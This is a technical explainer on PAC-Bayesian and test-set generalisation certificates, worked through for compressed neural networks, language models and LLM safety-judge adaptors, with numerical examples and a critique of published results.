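Holding data out is the better choice when the classifier can be trained nearly as well on fewer examples. Suppose the spam filter's owner has 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05. Training on all of them gives a training error of 1% and a divergence of 7, so Catoni's certificate is 0.0311. If the owner trains on 500 messages instead and the filter makes 5 mistakes on the other 500, the binomial test-set certificate is 0.0209. Even 8 mistakes would give 0.0287, so the test-set certificate is better unless losing half the training data raises the error rate to about 1.8%. If the divergence were 1, Catoni's certificate would be 0.0217, still slightly above 0.0209.

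A test-set certificate also applies to the single deterministic classifier that the owner deploys, however it was trained. It stops applying if the owner retrains on all 1,000 messages. If the owner tests several filters and keeps the best, the certificate needs a union bound over them.

Catoni's bound is more attractive when withholding each example makes the classifier noticeably worse, or when a test set would be too small to give a tight bound. With 100 test messages, one mistake gives a certificate of 0.047, and no mistakes gives 0.030. A learned prior is a compromise between Catoni's bound and a test set. If the posterior equals the learned prior, the bound is essentially a Chernoff test on the examples not used to learn the prior. The user can then move the posterior to fit those examples too.

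## Certifying neural networks and language models

A neural network can get a useful certificate from its training data if its weights fit into a short file. The length of the file bounds KL(Q‖P), no matter how many weights the network has.

### Priors from code lengths

Before seeing the data, the user fixes a code that describes each classifier h by a string of ℓ(h) bits. If no string is the start of another, the values 2^(−ℓ(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the user can give every h a prior probability of at least 2^(−ℓ(h)). For a posterior with all its weight on h,

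**KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ ℓ(h) ln 2.**

Each bit adds at most 0.69 to the divergence. If a network fits into 1,000 bits and makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, the certified bound on its error rate at δ = 0.05 can be as low as 6.7%.

Compressed files usually don't meet the condition, since one file can be the start of a longer one. Putting the file's length in front of it fixes this. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) allows for any length up to 2^72 bits, which takes 72 bits to encode. The Elias δ code, which uses fewer bits for smaller numbers, needs only 11 bits to encode the length of an 80-bit file.

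The code must also cover every choice the user made using the data. Picking the best of K training settings, for example, adds about log₂ K bits. Anything the user fixed before seeing the data adds no bits, including the architecture, the decompression program and even a pretrained model used as the starting point.

Some papers call the ideal version a Solomonoff prior, where ℓ(h) is the length of the shortest program that produces h. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but the certificate requires only an upper bound on it, which any working code gives.

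### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous certificates for large networks, without using compression. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then put a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and adjusted its means and variances by gradient descent to lower a PAC-Bayesian bound. They computed the final certificates with the kl bound.

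For the network with the lowest certificate of their six, the posterior had a training error of 2.8%, a divergence of 5,144 and a certificate of 16.1%. McAllester's formula would have given 24.5%. Even the kl bound was about five times the error on held-out images, which was about 3%. When Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with coin tosses, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the certificate correctly became vacuous.

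Zhou and colleagues used compression to certify a network for ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They deleted two-thirds of the network's weights, rounded the rest and compressed the result to 452 KiB. Adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights spread out the posterior, which reduced the effective size to 350 KiB. They used the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ above 1. The training error was 35% and the certified upper bound on the network's error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. The Hoeffding-type formula would have given a bound well over 100%.

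*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) used the same bound with much shorter descriptions of the networks. Each network was trained in a random subspace, where its weights were a random starting point plus a fixed random matrix times a short vector, so only the vector had to be encoded. The certified upper bound on the error for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 58.2%. It fell to 35.1% when training started from a network trained on ImageNet, because only the changes to that network had to be encoded.

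The next table converts file sizes into divergences and adds the certificate that a network of the same size would get with no training errors:

| Network | Bound | KL/n | With no training errors | Published certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | kl | 0.094 | 9% | 16.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, MNIST | Catoni's | 0.59 | 45% | 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | Catoni's | about 1.6 | about 80% | 96.5% |
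| Lotfi and colleagues, MNIST | Catoni's | 0.036 | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | Catoni's | about 0.2 | about 19% | 94.1% |

The 46% certificate for MNIST comes almost entirely from the size of the file. On ImageNet, a file about one-eighth as large improved the certificate by only 2.4 points (or 3 points, for the best result in the 2022 paper). The improvement was small because the smaller network must have misclassified over 70% of its training images, a figure found by solving the bound for the training error.

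Lotfi and colleagues also tried priors learned from part of the data, which lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate to 16.6%. But their best results came from leaving the prior's network unchanged, so the certificate was in effect a held-out test. They argue that such certificates don't explain why the network generalises, since all the learning happened before the bound applied. (Anyone who copies Catoni's formula from their appendix should restore the missing minus signs in the exponents. As printed, the formula goes to zero as λ grows.)

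### Language models

A language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so a bound that assumes independent examples can't treat each token as one. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as an example instead. They also derived bounds for shorter sequences cut from a fixed collection of text, but these apply only to other sequences from the same collection.

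They trained the models from scratch with SubLoRA, a method that combines random subspaces with low-rank changes to the weights. SubLoRA gave a non-vacuous bound on how often the model's first choice for the next token is wrong, while low-rank changes alone gave a vacuous one. This is a low bar, because a bound counts as non-vacuous if it is below the error rate of random guessing, which is more than 99.99% for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

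The bound was of Hoeffding type, and Catoni's would have been tighter because error rates near 100% fluctuate as little as those near zero. If the training error were 90% and the Hoeffding-type formula gave 96%, Catoni's bound at the best β would give about 93%.

### Safety judges with very small adaptors

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner, gets much lower certificates from an easier task. A safety judge is a language model that labels a prompt, or another model's response to it, as safe or unsafe. The judges start as guardrail models that already do this well and only need to learn a new set of safety rules. The guardrail model counts as part of the decoder, so the file contains only an adaptor, a small set of trained numbers that changes the model's behaviour.

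The experiments cover five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families. There are four benchmarks: Egida (792 training examples), OpenAI Moderation (1,344), Aegis 2.0 (28,984) and BeaverTails (300,567). The judges learn from all of these examples, and the same examples go into the bound. Lamb and colleagues compare several kinds of adaptor:

- LoRA, the standard method, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, the compressed adaptors took between 0.8 and 28 million bits.
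- LoRA-XS trains only a tiny square matrix for each weight matrix. For the smaller Llama Guard model, this took about 2,600 bits at the smallest setting.
- LoRA-GT, which is new, trains one, two or four numbers per layer and rounds them to a few levels. A single scale factor for the whole model converts the levels back into weights.

An adaptor for Llama Guard 3 8B with one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, takes 64 bits for the 32 layers plus 16 bits for a shared scale factor, or 80 bits in total. Using a separate scale factor for each layer increases the total to 576 bits.

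The certificates come from the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every β at once, with δ = 0.05. For zero-one loss, the ranges over the five models are:

| Benchmark | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
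| Aegis 2.0 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss, and LoRA's was vacuous in every one. Even the shortest LoRA adaptor on BeaverTails has a complexity term of about 1.87, which would give a certificate of 0.85 with no training errors. Replacing LoRA with LoRA-GT on BeaverTails lowered the certificate from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226, but raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

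Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, which is fair for most of the BeaverTails results. On Egida, however, the error rate rose by 3 to 9 percentage points from about 10%, and for Llama Guard 3 1B on Aegis, it rose from 11.8% to 28.2%.

They also certify the Brier score, but a "non-vacuous" certificate can still be higher than the score of a constant guess. A judge that always answers "50% likely to be unsafe" has a Brier score of exactly 0.25. All five LoRA-GT certificates on Egida are above that, between 0.307 and 0.337. On BeaverTails they are between 0.129 and 0.160, which guarantees a better score than the constant guess.

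### One certificate worked through

Take the 80-bit adaptor for Llama Guard 3 8B on Egida:

1. The Elias δ code for the length adds 11 bits, for a total of 91. A random seed, a flag for the file format and a few bits for the choice of settings add a little more, which this calculation ignores.
2. The divergence is at most 91 × ln 2 = 63.1.
3. The confidence term is ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) = 6.7 at n = 792.
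4. The complexity term is c = (63.1 + 6.7)/792 = 0.088.

The last input is the training error. The paper's tables give only test errors, so we use the test error of 14.3% instead. The best β is then 1.06, and the certificate is 0.326.

The published certificate is 0.382, which with c = 0.088 would require a training error of about 19%, or slightly less once the ignored bits are included. The difference isn't alarming, because Egida's test set has only 196 examples, so the test error has a standard error of 2.5 points.

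With the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the same adaptor has c = 0.00024. Qwen3Guard 8B, which also uses one 2-bit number per layer on this benchmark, has a test error of 16.2%. The formula then gives 0.170, and the published certificate is 0.169. Describing the adaptor therefore adds about 18 percentage points to the certificate on the smallest benchmark and less than one on the largest.

The number of bits per weight involves the same trade-off. Going from 2 to 4 bits adds 64 bits to this adaptor, or 44 units of divergence. On Egida, that is worthwhile only if it lowers the training error by 5.3 percentage points, or about 42 of the 792 possible mistakes. On BeaverTails, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. Lamb and colleagues indeed found that 2 bits gave the better average certificate on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits on the two large ones.

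The Egida certificate could be lower without any change to the judge. Since the judge is a single classifier from a finite set, the extra logarithm for tuning β is unnecessary. Dropping it lowers the certificate from 0.326 to 0.320. The 2-bit code also represents only three values (−1, 0 and 1), so a more efficient code could store 32 values in 51 bits instead of 64. Together, the two changes would give 0.306.

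A held-out test gives an even tighter bound on the small benchmarks. In the paper's comparison, a held-out kl bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayesian certificate once about 10% of the training data was withheld on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. Using only Egida's 196 test examples bounds the error rate of the judge above at 21%, compared with 38% from the 792 training examples.

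### How much the choice of bound mattered

Lamb and colleagues also computed their certificates with other bounds. The Hoeffding-type bounds were looser than Catoni's by about 0.015 on average, and those of Thiemann and Rivasplata by about 0.069. Lamb and colleagues explain that the other bounds have a penalty that scales as √(KL/n), whereas Catoni's uses the exponential moment.

This explanation works for judges with almost no training errors, but these judges have more. The LoRA-GT test errors for zero-one loss range from 13% to 28%, and the training errors are presumably similar. At a training error of 16%, the penalty in Catoni's bound also scales as √(KL/n) once c is small. It is about 0.52√c, compared with 0.57√c for the Thiemann and Rivasplata bounds and 0.71√c for Hoeffding-type bounds.

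The average also hides a change in the order. For the 80-bit adaptor with a training error of 16%, the certificates are:

| Examples | Catoni's, every β at once | Hoeffding-type | Thiemann and Rivasplata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.438 |
| 1,344 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.351 |
| 28,984 | 0.187 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| 300,567 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0.169 |

The Thiemann and Rivasplata bounds rank last on the small benchmarks, where the certified risk is above 1/4, and second on the large ones. So most of the 0.069 probably comes from cases where c is large.

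At these error rates, shortening the adaptor affects the certificate far more than the choice of bound does. On Egida, shortening it from 576 bits to 80 lowers c from about 0.53 to 0.088. At a training error of 16%, this lowers the certificate from about 0.66 to 0.35.

The paper also contrasts its bound with the "fixed-λ" bound of earlier compression work, but Zhou and colleagues and the 2022 paper on image classifiers had already used a version that lets λ depend on the data, which makes the bound somewhat looser. In 2026, Bazinet and colleagues applied their surrogate method to networks as large as GPT-2, but still certified the surrogates with looser square-root bounds. The kl bound for zero-one loss would tighten those certificates without more data.

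### What the certificate leaves out

The distribution that a judge's certificate covers depends on the model that writes the responses, its system prompt and sampling settings, and the users' prompts. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B and the Aegis responses from Mistral-7B, both small models from 2023. A certificate from either benchmark doesn't apply when the judge evaluates a newer model's responses.

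Egida mixes responses from ten models, so its certificates apply to the mixture rather than to any single model. Lamb and colleagues removed very long prompts and responses from Egida and Aegis, so the certificates for both don't cover long conversations.

When 5% of cases come from a new source and the rest stay the same, the error rate can exceed the certificate by at most 5 percentage points. An attacker who searches for prompts that fool the judge can change much more of the traffic than that. The remedy is to label a fresh sample from the new distribution. Because the adaptor is already fixed, this sample works as an ordinary test set, and the new bound needs no penalty for the adaptor's description.

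**Dependent examples.** Several responses to one prompt, or several turns of one conversation, carry less information than the same number of independent examples. If the BeaverTails examples came in groups of ten identical copies, the effective sample size would be about 30,000, and the certificate in the worked example would rise from 0.170 to 0.189.

The bound includes no penalty for the guardrail model only if its developers fixed the model without using the examples in the bound. All four benchmarks are public. Lamb and colleagues say they aren't aware that any benchmark was in the models' training data, but an outsider can't easily check this. If one was, the prior depends on the sample and the certificate is invalid.

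The bound limits how often the judge disagrees with the labels, which on Egida come from a majority vote of five annotators. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the judge's true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the bound.

Zero-one loss counts a false alarm and a missed danger equally. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5%, well below every certificate in the paper. A user who cares about missed dangers can certify the rate of missed dangers separately, using only the unsafe examples, but the smaller sample makes the certificate looser.
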